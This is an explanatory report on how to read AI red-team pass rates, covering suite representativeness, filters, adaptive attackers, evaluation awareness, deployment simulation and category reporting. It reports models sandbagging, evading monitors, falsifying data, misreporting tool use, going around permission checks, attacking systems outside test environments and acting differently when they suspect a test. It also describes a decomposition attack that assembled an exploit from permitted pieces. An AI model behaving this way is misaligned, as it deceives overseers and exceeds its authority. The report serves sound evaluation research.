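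Developers' own test suites tend to overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because they select for cases likely to cause failures. OpenAI warns of this for its main safety tests, for its tests for users under 18, which concentrate on difficult and rare situations, and for its test of factual accuracy, which uses conversations that users had flagged for errors. The same may not be true for users who are trying to cause failures, because nobody has shown that the test cases are as hard as what those users will send.

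### How two public suites compare with real queries

To measure the gap between tests and ordinary use, Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words in each prompt and by a neural network's representation of its meaning.

| | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
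|---|---|---|
| Suite prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Suite prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The suite prompts resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble the real queries. Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of prompts and found that the two suites are about as far from each other as from the real queries. A tester therefore can't approximate real use by combining them. This finding also makes the distance between the suites and the real queries harder to interpret. Two sets of harmful requests are about as far apart, so the distance can't be attributed only to what is special about ordinary use.

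The 9,089 queries came from ordinary users, few of whom were attempting an attack. The comparison therefore shows that the suites don't represent everyday traffic, which their makers never meant them to do. The suites could still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur makes no claim about that because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the present suites.

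Different wording also doesn't prove different failure rates, since a model may refuse a blunt AdvBench request and a chatty version of it equally reliably. Kaur's measurements are still a reason to demand evidence for the linking assumption. The best evidence would be a comparison of test results with failures after release, such as the OpenAI comparison described below.

### The model and the product around it

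Anthropic reports two failure rates for Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful single messages. The 5.33% rate measures the model's behaviour through the API with no system prompt, and the 0.47% rate measures its behaviour on claude.ai.

The 5.33% rate describes the model's behaviour without a system prompt. Researchers need this figure to know what the model's training achieved. It is also the better starting point for a software company that builds its own product on the API, but its system prompt will change the rate, so the company has to test the finished product. The 0.47% rate is closer to what would happen if somebody sent the same messages on claude.ai.

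Both tests left out Anthropic's real-time probes, which check conversations as they happen, and its monitoring and investigation afterwards, so neither figure covers all of the company's protections. A probe that only blocks answers could lower the 0.47% but not raise it, though it would also block some harmless answers. Monitoring afterwards can't undo a harmful answer the user has already read, but it can lead the company to close the account, which limits how many more answers that user gets.

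The tester can find the combined failure rate of the model and filter only by running the whole system. If a filter catches 90% of harmful answers in its own test, multiplying the rates would reduce 0.47% to 0.047%. But this assumes that the filter catches the answers the model let through as often as it catches harmful answers in general. The ones the model let through are probably less obvious, like the advice on safer injection that accounts for some of Fable 5.1's failures. If the filter caught only 20% of the answers the model let through, the combined rate would be about 0.38%.

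Product features can also shrink the difference between two models. In OpenAI's test of workplace software, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unauthorised outcome 18.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 3.4%, a ratio of more than five to one. With the confirmation policy on, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a ratio of less than three to one. A customer who used the first pair of rates to choose between the two products would overestimate the difference.

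Some protections depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. Another protection, called safety context, combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations. The model may therefore answer a tester with a new account differently from a flagged user who sends the same prompt, and the pass rate describes only accounts like the tester's.

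According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A refusal rate measured on Fable with its safeguards on would be a poor guide to what those organisations can get from Mythos.

### Attackers who change their approach

A fixed suite contains only attacks already known when it was written. After release, attackers read the refusals, try something else and tell one another what worked. A high pass rate on the suite is therefore weakest as evidence of how the model will respond to the people most determined to get harmful help.

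Kaur distinguishes *behavioural safety*, which is refusing particular wordings of a request, from *structural safety*, which is avoiding the harm however someone asks for it. Published attacks have succeeded by rewording or translating requests that models refuse in their original form, so a model can have behavioural safety without structural safety. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between a model's results on known attacks and on new families of attack. If a model withstands 99% of the known attacks and 90% of the new ones, the 90% is the better guide to how it will behave in the months after release.

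Developers can partly estimate how well a model will resist attacks after release by testing it against held-out attackers, whose output they never use in training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI held out the attacker that wrote half of the fixed jailbreak prompts, as well as the adaptive attackers in its test of whole conversations. OpenAI describes the adaptive attackers as quite different from those it trained against, and Astra still did better against them than earlier models did. This is good evidence that Astra learned something more general than how to resist the attackers used in training. It is weaker evidence of how well Astra would resist outsiders, since the adaptive attackers all came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises. The tests also ran without the product's safeguards, which would make an outsider's task harder.

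Anthropic has published both kinds of result for the filters that block harmful cybersecurity work on Fable 5.1. The filters got the highest possible score on a fixed set of harmful examples, but Anthropic says it doesn't expect them to be perfectly robust, and it paid outside teams to attack the whole system.

One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests but got no working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaches, and Anthropic judged one to be work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had obtained separate pieces of help that the policy also allows, without revealing their purpose. Four of those ten sessions led to a working exploit, each time with a second, less capable model doing the most dangerous part.

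A pass rate that counts individual answers would record nearly all of this as success, because the policy allowed each request on its own. The harm came from the combination, so judging answers one at a time would miss it. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what the testers could already do, but confirming this would require a run without Fable 5.1.

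In another test, Gray Swan's trained attacker tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions and 100 questions with both good and bad uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. No successes in 100 questions is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and that limit applies only to this attacker. A different attacker could get different results. Claude Opus 5, for example, withstood most of the hidden instructions from Gray Swan's original attacker but few of those from its stronger one.

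A failed attack is therefore evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and access. Seventy-four hours of expert work is a serious effort for a test, but 100 amateurs who each spend an hour on the day of release will put in more time, though perhaps with less skill. More attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, and after release nobody fixes the number of attempts in advance.

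### Models that recognise a test

Anyone who uses a pass rate to predict behaviour after release is also assuming that the model behaves in a test as it would with a real user. That assumption has become harder to defend, because current models often detect that they are being tested.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognisable tests are by giving GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking it which came from tests. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a typical name.

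The study included tests of scheming, cheating, programming and mathematics, but no harmful requests like those in a red-team suite. Blunt requests for help with serious crimes are probably at least as easy to recognise, but that is an inference. A model that can identify a test when asked may also not do so unprompted. Statements that it was being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 26.8% of the scheming tests, 1.2% of the cheating tests and none of the programming or mathematics tests.

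More recent models mention being evaluated more often in their reasoning. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. Astra also misbehaved much less than its predecessor. In a simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site Transformer wrote that it is hard to know whether Astra is safe "or just knew it was being graded". OpenAI reports that Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because of this awareness and the three-day testing period.

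Anthropic looks for the same thing inside the model, using tools that read its internal activity. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the tools linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages aren't comparable with Apollo's, which are based on what a model writes in its reasoning.

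cheema's complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness affects a choice but gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changes, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because both directions are possible. A model may behave better when it suspects a test. It may also behave worse, if it decides that nothing in the test is real and so nothing can be harmed.

The UK's AI Security Institute encountered the second possibility when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is fake, the test overstates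 the danger. But the institute notes that in past security incidents, other developers' models wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before going out of bounds.

For a clean result, the damage is easiest to see in a worst case. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test prompts and behaves well on all of those, while in real use it never suspects anything. The test then measures the model's real failure rate multiplied by (1 − a), so the tester has to divide the upper bound by (1 − a). For 520 prompts without a failure, the bounds are:

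| Share of prompts recognised | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 57% |

Running more prompts would restore the bound here, though it would take more work. It would not help if the model makes one decision for the whole suite. Kaur points out that all the results then depend on that decision, so adding more of them can reveal only so much. If a tester thinks an unacceptable model has a 10% chance of recognising the suite and behaving perfectly throughout, then such a model will pass at least 10% of the time. Even a million clean answers therefore can't cut the odds that the model is unacceptable by more than a factor of ten.

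Testers sometimes discard the samples in which the model mentions a test, to see whether the result holds. This is worth doing, but it misses cases in which the model recognises a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes. A more informative check is to send the same requests in two forms, one resembling a test and the other an ordinary message, and compare the failure rates. If the model does not recognise the ordinary-looking requests as tests, the difference estimates the effect that cheema says is missing.

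### Forecasts checked against what happened

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid both unrepresentative prompts and recognisable tests by reusing real conversations. In their method, deployment simulation, they take a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a judge checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

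Comparisons of model behaviour before and after release are rare because they need private data from both periods. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates after release, although they had updated the method after the model came out. They made the forecasts for the three earlier models in retrospect.

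The researchers also checked how well the hard prompts in OpenAI's usual tests predict behaviour in use. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose rate in use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and checked whether simulation and the hard prompts had each predicted the direction of the change. Simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 13, about as often as a coin flip. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the 95% Wilson interval for the hard prompts runs from 29% to 77%. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on the linking assumption, and it does not support the idea that a better score on hard prompts means fewer failures in use.

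Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. The table shows how often simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than an estimate from the hard prompts did, and how often it came closer than assuming that the rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

| Change in the rate after release | Closer than hard prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
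|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All categories | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, simulation predicted rates no better than assuming they would stay the same. It did better than that assumption when rates changed, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. If a harm occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast within a factor of five could be anywhere from 4 to 100.

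The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behaved. They calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An automated search of the simulated replies would still have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. At that time nobody had thought of the behaviour, so no test for it existed.

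The study also suggests that a system's failure rate in use changes over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than it did from one model to the next. A forecast can therefore be right for one month and wrong for another, even if the model's weights stay the same. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this variation.

#### Forecasts by outsiders

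Outside testers, who have no access to private conversations, can use public ones instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private data.

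For the three most recent models, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. That is useful accuracy from data two or three years old, but the range was wide, with 95% of the forecasts within a factor of 11. The method did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour that arise mostly when a model uses tools or works on its own, such as misreporting what work it has finished. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat is of little use for forecasting behaviour on such tasks, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages. By the rule of three, failures rarer than about three in 100,000 replies may well not appear at all in a sample of 100,000 conversations.

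#### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI simulated programming work before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the last step of each. Another model imitated the files and services the agents would have used, so no real system was at risk.

OpenAI counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. Its monitor flagged 34 such actions for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, though 34 flags are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.09%. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. But one kind of behaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials, became more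 common, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

The comparison is less secure because the monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning. Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would make the real gap smaller. Mentions of being tested also appeared in 9.6% of Astra's simulated tasks and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original records. When OpenAI excluded tasks with such mentions from either model, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. When a judge had to identify the real record in a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

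OpenAI presents the result mainly as a sign of what to expect inside the company, because its employees use Codex differently from customers. The tasks also came from people doing their jobs, so they can show how often Astra oversteps while helping an honest user, but not how often it would help a dishonest one. OpenAI therefore describes simulation as a complement to targeted tests and red teaming.

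This method, too, is likely to miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection, which resembles how Angell and colleagues estimate rare failures on single prompts. Neither approach helps if the failure depends on a new tool or ability that no past conversation involves.

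### What only observation can supply

Once a system is in use, a developer can draw a random sample of conversations and count the failures. This measures the rate in use directly, with no linking assumption, provided the sample covers the use that matters, which it often doesn't. For example, Williams and colleagues analysed real conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. People with something to hide may well prefer temporary chats, so a rate from this sample could be accurate for most users but too low for the most dangerous ones.

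As in a test, the developer also needs an accurate judge and, for rare failures, a very large sample. Automated monitoring can cover far more than people could read. When it released Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all external use in which the model works with tools for misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of new models before release. It found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks or safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. This rate can't be compared with the 0.063% for Astra, because the two companies count different units and different behaviour.

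Anthropic adds that its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance and no long-running deception. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have caught such behaviour. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and OpenAI found that Astra could evade the company's monitors when told to underperform secretly in tests. Anthropic's finding is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with a more reliable monitor, although these experiments don't show that either model does such things on its own.

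Monitoring also covers only the conversation. If a chatbot writes a scam email, its developer may find out, but rarely learns whether anyone lost money. Developers of open-weight models see even less, since people can run those models on their own computers.

Incident reports start with something that went wrong, so they can reveal failures that no test suite covered. OpenAI built one of its tests of Astra after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models had misbehaved seriously while attempting very hard hacking exercises. The new test gives a model a way to cheat by attacking a system outside the exercise. At the highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's result covers only two planted targets in unusually difficult tasks.

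Incidents can also change a developer's overall judgement when its test scores have hardly moved. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The same card describes a smaller incident where an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment.

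Incident reports can't supply a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported. User reports are also biased. People complain when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer, which is how OpenAI can collect conversations with factual errors, but a fraudster who gets the help he wanted has no reason to complain. User reports will therefore include almost no cases of harm that the user intended, however often the system fails.

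Bug bounties pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, which gives skilled people a reason to disclose failures they might otherwise keep to themselves. Each confirmed report proves that a failure is possible. But the number of reports depends on the size of the reward and how many people take part, so a month with few reports may mean only that fewer people were looking. Some people may also earn more by selling what they find than by reporting it.

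Grading jailbreaks by severity is more useful than counting them. Anthropic grades them on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. As of the September card, it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning one that is serious on all four criteria. In a pass rate, a weakness that took an expert a week to find and works on one task would count as a single failure, the same as one that anybody can copy from a forum.

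## Writing and checking a report by category

Suppose the company that tested its chatbot on fraud expands the suite to four categories and runs it on version 3. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 12 of 600 prompts about fraud, 2 of 400 about self-harm, none of 300 about weapons and none of 700 about child safety. With 14 failures in 2,000 trials, the company could truthfully publish a pass rate of 99.3%. A bank or a school deciding whether to use the chatbot would need the results for each category.

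### From raw counts to a table

The company starts by stating the conditions that apply to every category:

"We tested version 3 of the chatbot with its production system prompt and filters on. We sent each prompt in suite 2.1 once, as a single message in English, between 9 and 11 November 2026. Judge 1.4 graded the answers against our June 2026 usage policy, and people checked its verdicts."

A condition that differs between categories needs its own column. For example, if each weapons prompt got five tries and the others got one, readers need to see the number of tries next to the results.

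The first half of the table defines each category by its threat model and gives the counts. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals for categories with failures and one-sided 95% upper bounds for categories with none.

| Category and threat model | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: a user openly asks for help with a common consumer fraud | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.5% |
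| Self-harm: a user at risk asks for a method or encouragement | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Weapons: a novice asks for help making a weapon | 300 | 0 | 0% | below 1.0% |
| Child safety: an adult asks for help exploiting a child | 700 | 0 | 0% | below 0.43% |

The bound for weapons is too low if the prompts are not independent. Suppose the company wrote 30 weapons requests and reworded each to make a family of ten, but wrote every prompt in the other categories separately. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 weapons prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur advises against publishing this rough figure because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials. The beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 1.4%.

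The company can't estimate the 0.1 from a run with no failures, but it could estimate it by running the same prompts on a less safe model that fails on some of them. That model's failures may cluster differently, though. If the company has no estimate, the most cautious choice is to count each family as one prompt, which gives a bound of 9.5%. The company should publish the 1.0% and the 1.4% together and state the assumption behind each.

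The second half of the table covers the judge's errors, the over-refusal rate and a rerun of version 2 on the same suite.

| Category | Check on the judge | Over-refusal | Failures, version 2 → version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 7 false alarms removed, up to 7 misses possible | 6 of 300 (2%) | 21 → 12 |
| Self-harm | 5 false alarms removed, up to 4 misses possible | 27 of 300 (9%) | 1 → 2 |
| Weapons | People read every answer | 12 of 300 (4%) | 0 → 0 |
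| Child safety | People read every answer | 9 of 300 (3%) | 3 → 0 |

People read all 1,000 answers in the clean categories because a single missed failure would mean a category was no longer clean. In weapons, it would also raise the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, even with independent prompts. For fraud and self-harm, people reread the 26 answers the judge had flagged and confirmed 14 as failures. They also read a random 200 of the answers it had passed in each category and found no missed failures. At 95% confidence, the judge could still have missed up to seven failures in fraud and four in self-harm. The self-harm count could therefore be six instead of two, and the interval in the first table doesn't account for this.

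The apparent large improvement on fraud in the rerun could be due to chance. Thirteen prompts defeated only version 2, four defeated only version 3, and eight defeated both. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. But because the company compared four categories, Holm's method requires the smallest of the four p-values to be below 1.25%. Testing with new fraud prompts would show whether the improvement is real.

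### Sentences the data support

Each row supports a fairly narrow sentence, and a slightly shorter or livelier version of it often goes too far.

| Category | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | "Version 3 gave harmful answers to 12 of 600 fraud requests, each sent once." | "Version 3 stops 98% of fraudsters." |
| Self-harm | "Version 3 gave 2 harmful answers to 400 requests, and refused 27 of 300 acceptable ones." | "Version 3 is safer on self-harm than on fraud." |
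| Weapons | "We found no failures in 300 prompts. The failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 1.4%, if our assumption about related prompts is right." | "Version 3 does not help people make weapons." |
| Child safety | "We found no failures in 700 prompts, so the failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.43%." | "Child safety is version 3's strongest category." |

The unsupported sentence about fraud makes a claim about people, although the results are about requests. A fraudster can try again, but the company sent each prompt only once. The unsupported sentence about self-harm ranks two categories that have different rubrics and may have prompts of different difficulty.

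The sentence about weapons presents a lack of observed failures as a fact about the model. A chatbot that helped with one weapons request in 1,000 would pass 300 independent prompts 74% of the time. Even a claim to have ruled out a 1% failure rate is doubtful. It requires 299 independent prompts with no failures, and the company used 300. With the correlation of 0.1, a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would pass the whole weapons test about 12% of the time, more than the 5% that the claim allows.

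The mistake in the sentence about child safety is the easiest to make, because 0.43% looks better than 1.0%. The chatbot had a perfect score in both categories. The bounds differ only because the company wrote more prompts for one category than the other and, when correlation is accounted for, because it reworded the weapons prompts.

### A headline for the whole test

An honest summary could read:

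"In 2,000 single-message test requests, version 3 gave 14 harmful answers, 12 of them about fraud. It gave none about weapons or child safety, but its failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1.4% for weapons and 0.4% for child safety. It refused 9% of acceptable questions about self-harm. We did not test repeated attempts, long conversations or languages other than English."

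This is much longer than "99.3% safe". If the company has space for only one sentence, it could write, "In a test of single messages, version 3 failed on 2% of fraud prompts and on none of the weapons or child safety prompts." A reader would still need the table, but would know where the failures were.

The overall pass rate of 99.3% hides the fraud result because half of the prompts came from categories with no failures. If the company added another 2,000 child safety prompts and the chatbot passed them all, the overall rate would rise to 99.65% without the chatbot being any safer. The overall rate also doesn't depend on which harms the failures involve. A chatbot that failed on 12 weapons prompts and no fraud prompts would have the same rate, although it would give harmful help with 4% of the weapons requests. The overall rate leaves out over-refusal too, which is the chatbot's most obvious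 problem with self-harm in this example.

### What researchers and institutes advise

Kaur's template for results with no failures has 22 fields to fill in for each harm category and each model. They include the exact number of trials and failures, what counts as a trial, the bounds with and without an allowance for related prompts, and the strongest claim the test can support. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how much related prompts reduced the information in the test.

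Laboratories already hold the counts the template requires, but some other fields need new experiments, contrary to Kaur's claim that laboratories have all the data. One such field is the result on a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harm. Suppose the company runs its 300 weapons prompts on an open-weight model without safety training. If that model gives harmful help with 270 of them, the chatbot's clean result shows that it withholds such help. If the model does so with only 15, most of the prompts may be too weak to draw harmful help from any model. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

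For rates that people will compare, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that complying with each prompt would be a violation, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. Wan and colleagues concentrate on the judge. They want researchers to describe their standard of harm, including whether an answer must be able to cause harm to count as harmful or only has to comply with the prompt. They also recommend checking the judge on a small labelled sample, noting what the labellers know about the subject, and publishing the judge's prompt, version and cut-off. For comparisons, they suggest considering a second judge to see whether the conclusion holds.

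Official guidance is less specific to red teaming. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide is voluntary and covers automated tests of language models, mainly of their capabilities. Its practices include quantifying uncertainty, considering whether to release results for individual test items, and qualifying claims. NIST's list of updates in early December included no final version. NIST's newest draft is about uplift, meaning how much AI helps people do something.

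Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks the institute to go further and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. A system with rare but very damaging failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent, harmless failures. The company in the example has only 14 failures, so it could describe each one in a sentence. The Princeton researchers also ran each task five times to distinguish systems that always fail on the same tasks from those that fail unpredictably. The company sent each prompt only once, so it can't tell whether its 12 fraud failures would happen again.

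The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of government institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its guide, *Best Practice* (July 2026), explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, but its advice on automated grading still applies. Testers should check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and use the same criteria and graders for every system they compare. MLCommons instead publishes grades by category on a common scale, so developers don't each have to design their own report.

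| Source | What a tester should report or do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur | Exact counts, bounds, related prompts, the strongest supported claim | Mostly record-keeping, plus experiments for a few fields |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | A defined quantity, valid prompts, judge accuracy by system and attack | Expert time, and new labels for every system |
| Wan and colleagues | The standard of harm, a checked judge, its settings, perhaps a second judge | A small labelled sample and more computing |
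| NIST draft | Uncertainty, results for individual items, qualified claims | Analysis, and a review of what is safe to release |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | A stated purpose, the same graders throughout, scores checked by people | Labelling time |

The clearest agreement is that testers should say what they are measuring, which many still don't do. NIST has written that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". There is also wide agreement that automated judges should be checked against human judgments.

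Each of these three lists has gaps. Kaur's template has no field for the judge's accuracy or the system's configuration, so a company could complete all 22 fields and still publish a rate made up mostly of false alarms. The recommendations from Chouldechova and colleagues and from Wan and colleagues don't include a sample size or an interval. The worked table combines the three lists and adds over-refusal, the date and the rerun.

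Reading answers is the most work in the example. For version 3 alone, people read 1,426 answers, which takes about 48 hours at two minutes each. Publishing the exact counts takes almost no extra work, because the company already needed them to calculate the 99.3%. A small company that can't do all of this should publish the counts and conditions first, then have people read answers in the categories where a missed failure would do the most harm.

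Kaur also recommends that before testing, developers register their categories, the failure rates they need to detect and their decision rules. This takes little work, but it prevents a company from merging fraud with child safety after seeing the results. The merged category would have 12 failures in 1,300 prompts, or 0.9%, less than half the rate for fraud alone.

### What a company may withhold

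A company has good reason to withhold its prompts, the harmful answers and the details of any attack that worked. Attackers could copy them, and developers could train on the prompts, which would spoil the test. The international network advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of such training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that prevents models from being exposed to its test data in advance for the same reason.

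Neither reason justifies hiding the number of prompts, the number of failures, the judge's error rates or the date. Readers need to know whether the company sent 300 weapons prompts or 3,000 to interpret a result of zero failures, and that number gives an attacker nothing useful.

Some items can be published in part. Wan and colleagues want the judge's instructions published, but a weapons rubric that lists the technical details to look for could help an attacker. The company can publish the general rule and keep the list private. It can also describe failures by type ("a working template for a scam email") without reproducing them.

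The Princeton researchers consider full transcripts essential for evaluating the safety of AI agents, which conflicts with keeping prompts private. A company can resolve much of the conflict by publishing a file that omits the text of prompts and responses but lists each prompt's number, category, family number and verdict for each version. With this file, readers can recalculate every interval, measure how any failures cluster, and compare the versions prompt by prompt. The company can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. An auditor who later sees the prompts can then confirm that they are the ones the company registered.

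Readers still have to trust the company's description of its prompts unless an outsider reads them. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain private test sets under controlled access. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the US standards institute is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems when the data, models or benchmarks can't be shared. Until such methods are in common use, a company can let an outside expert read a random sample of prompts and answers under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the expert's verdict on whether the prompts fit their categories.

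### Questions to ask of someone else's report

These questions are in order, because a missing answer near the top undermines more of what follows.

| Question | What a missing answer rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. What counted as a failure, and under which policy? | Any conclusion about harm |
| 2. Which model, system prompt and filters did the testers use? | Applying the rate to a particular product |
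| 3. What was one trial, and how many tries did the attacker get? | Comparing the rate with any other, or judging resistance to persistent attackers |
| 4. How many prompts and failures were there in each category? | Any interval or bound, and any claim about a single category |
| 5. How many prompts were versions of one another? | Taking a bound based on the full number of prompts at face value |
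| 6. Who checked the judge, on which answers? | Trusting very low rates or small differences |
| 7. How often did the system refuse acceptable requests on the same subjects? | Calling the system safer rather than more evasive |
| 8. Did the testers run both systems on the same version of the suite? | Any claim of improvement or decline |
| 9. Did they choose the categories and thresholds before seeing the results? | Treating the best or worst category as a discovery |
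| 10. What evidence connects the prompts with real use? | Any prediction of how often the system will fail after release |

A report can still be useful if it leaves some questions unanswered. If it answers the first four questions but not the eighth, a reader can learn how one system did on one test but has to ignore any claim that the system is safer than another.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra in workplace software do well on the second question because they include separate rates with and without the confirmation policy. They fall short on the fourth because they omit the number of tests, which makes a rate of 0.0% hard to interpret. Zero failures in 10 independent tests and zero in 1,000 would both appear as 0.0%, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. A company worried about destructive actions can't tell which case is closer to the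 truth, so it should ask OpenAI for the counts.
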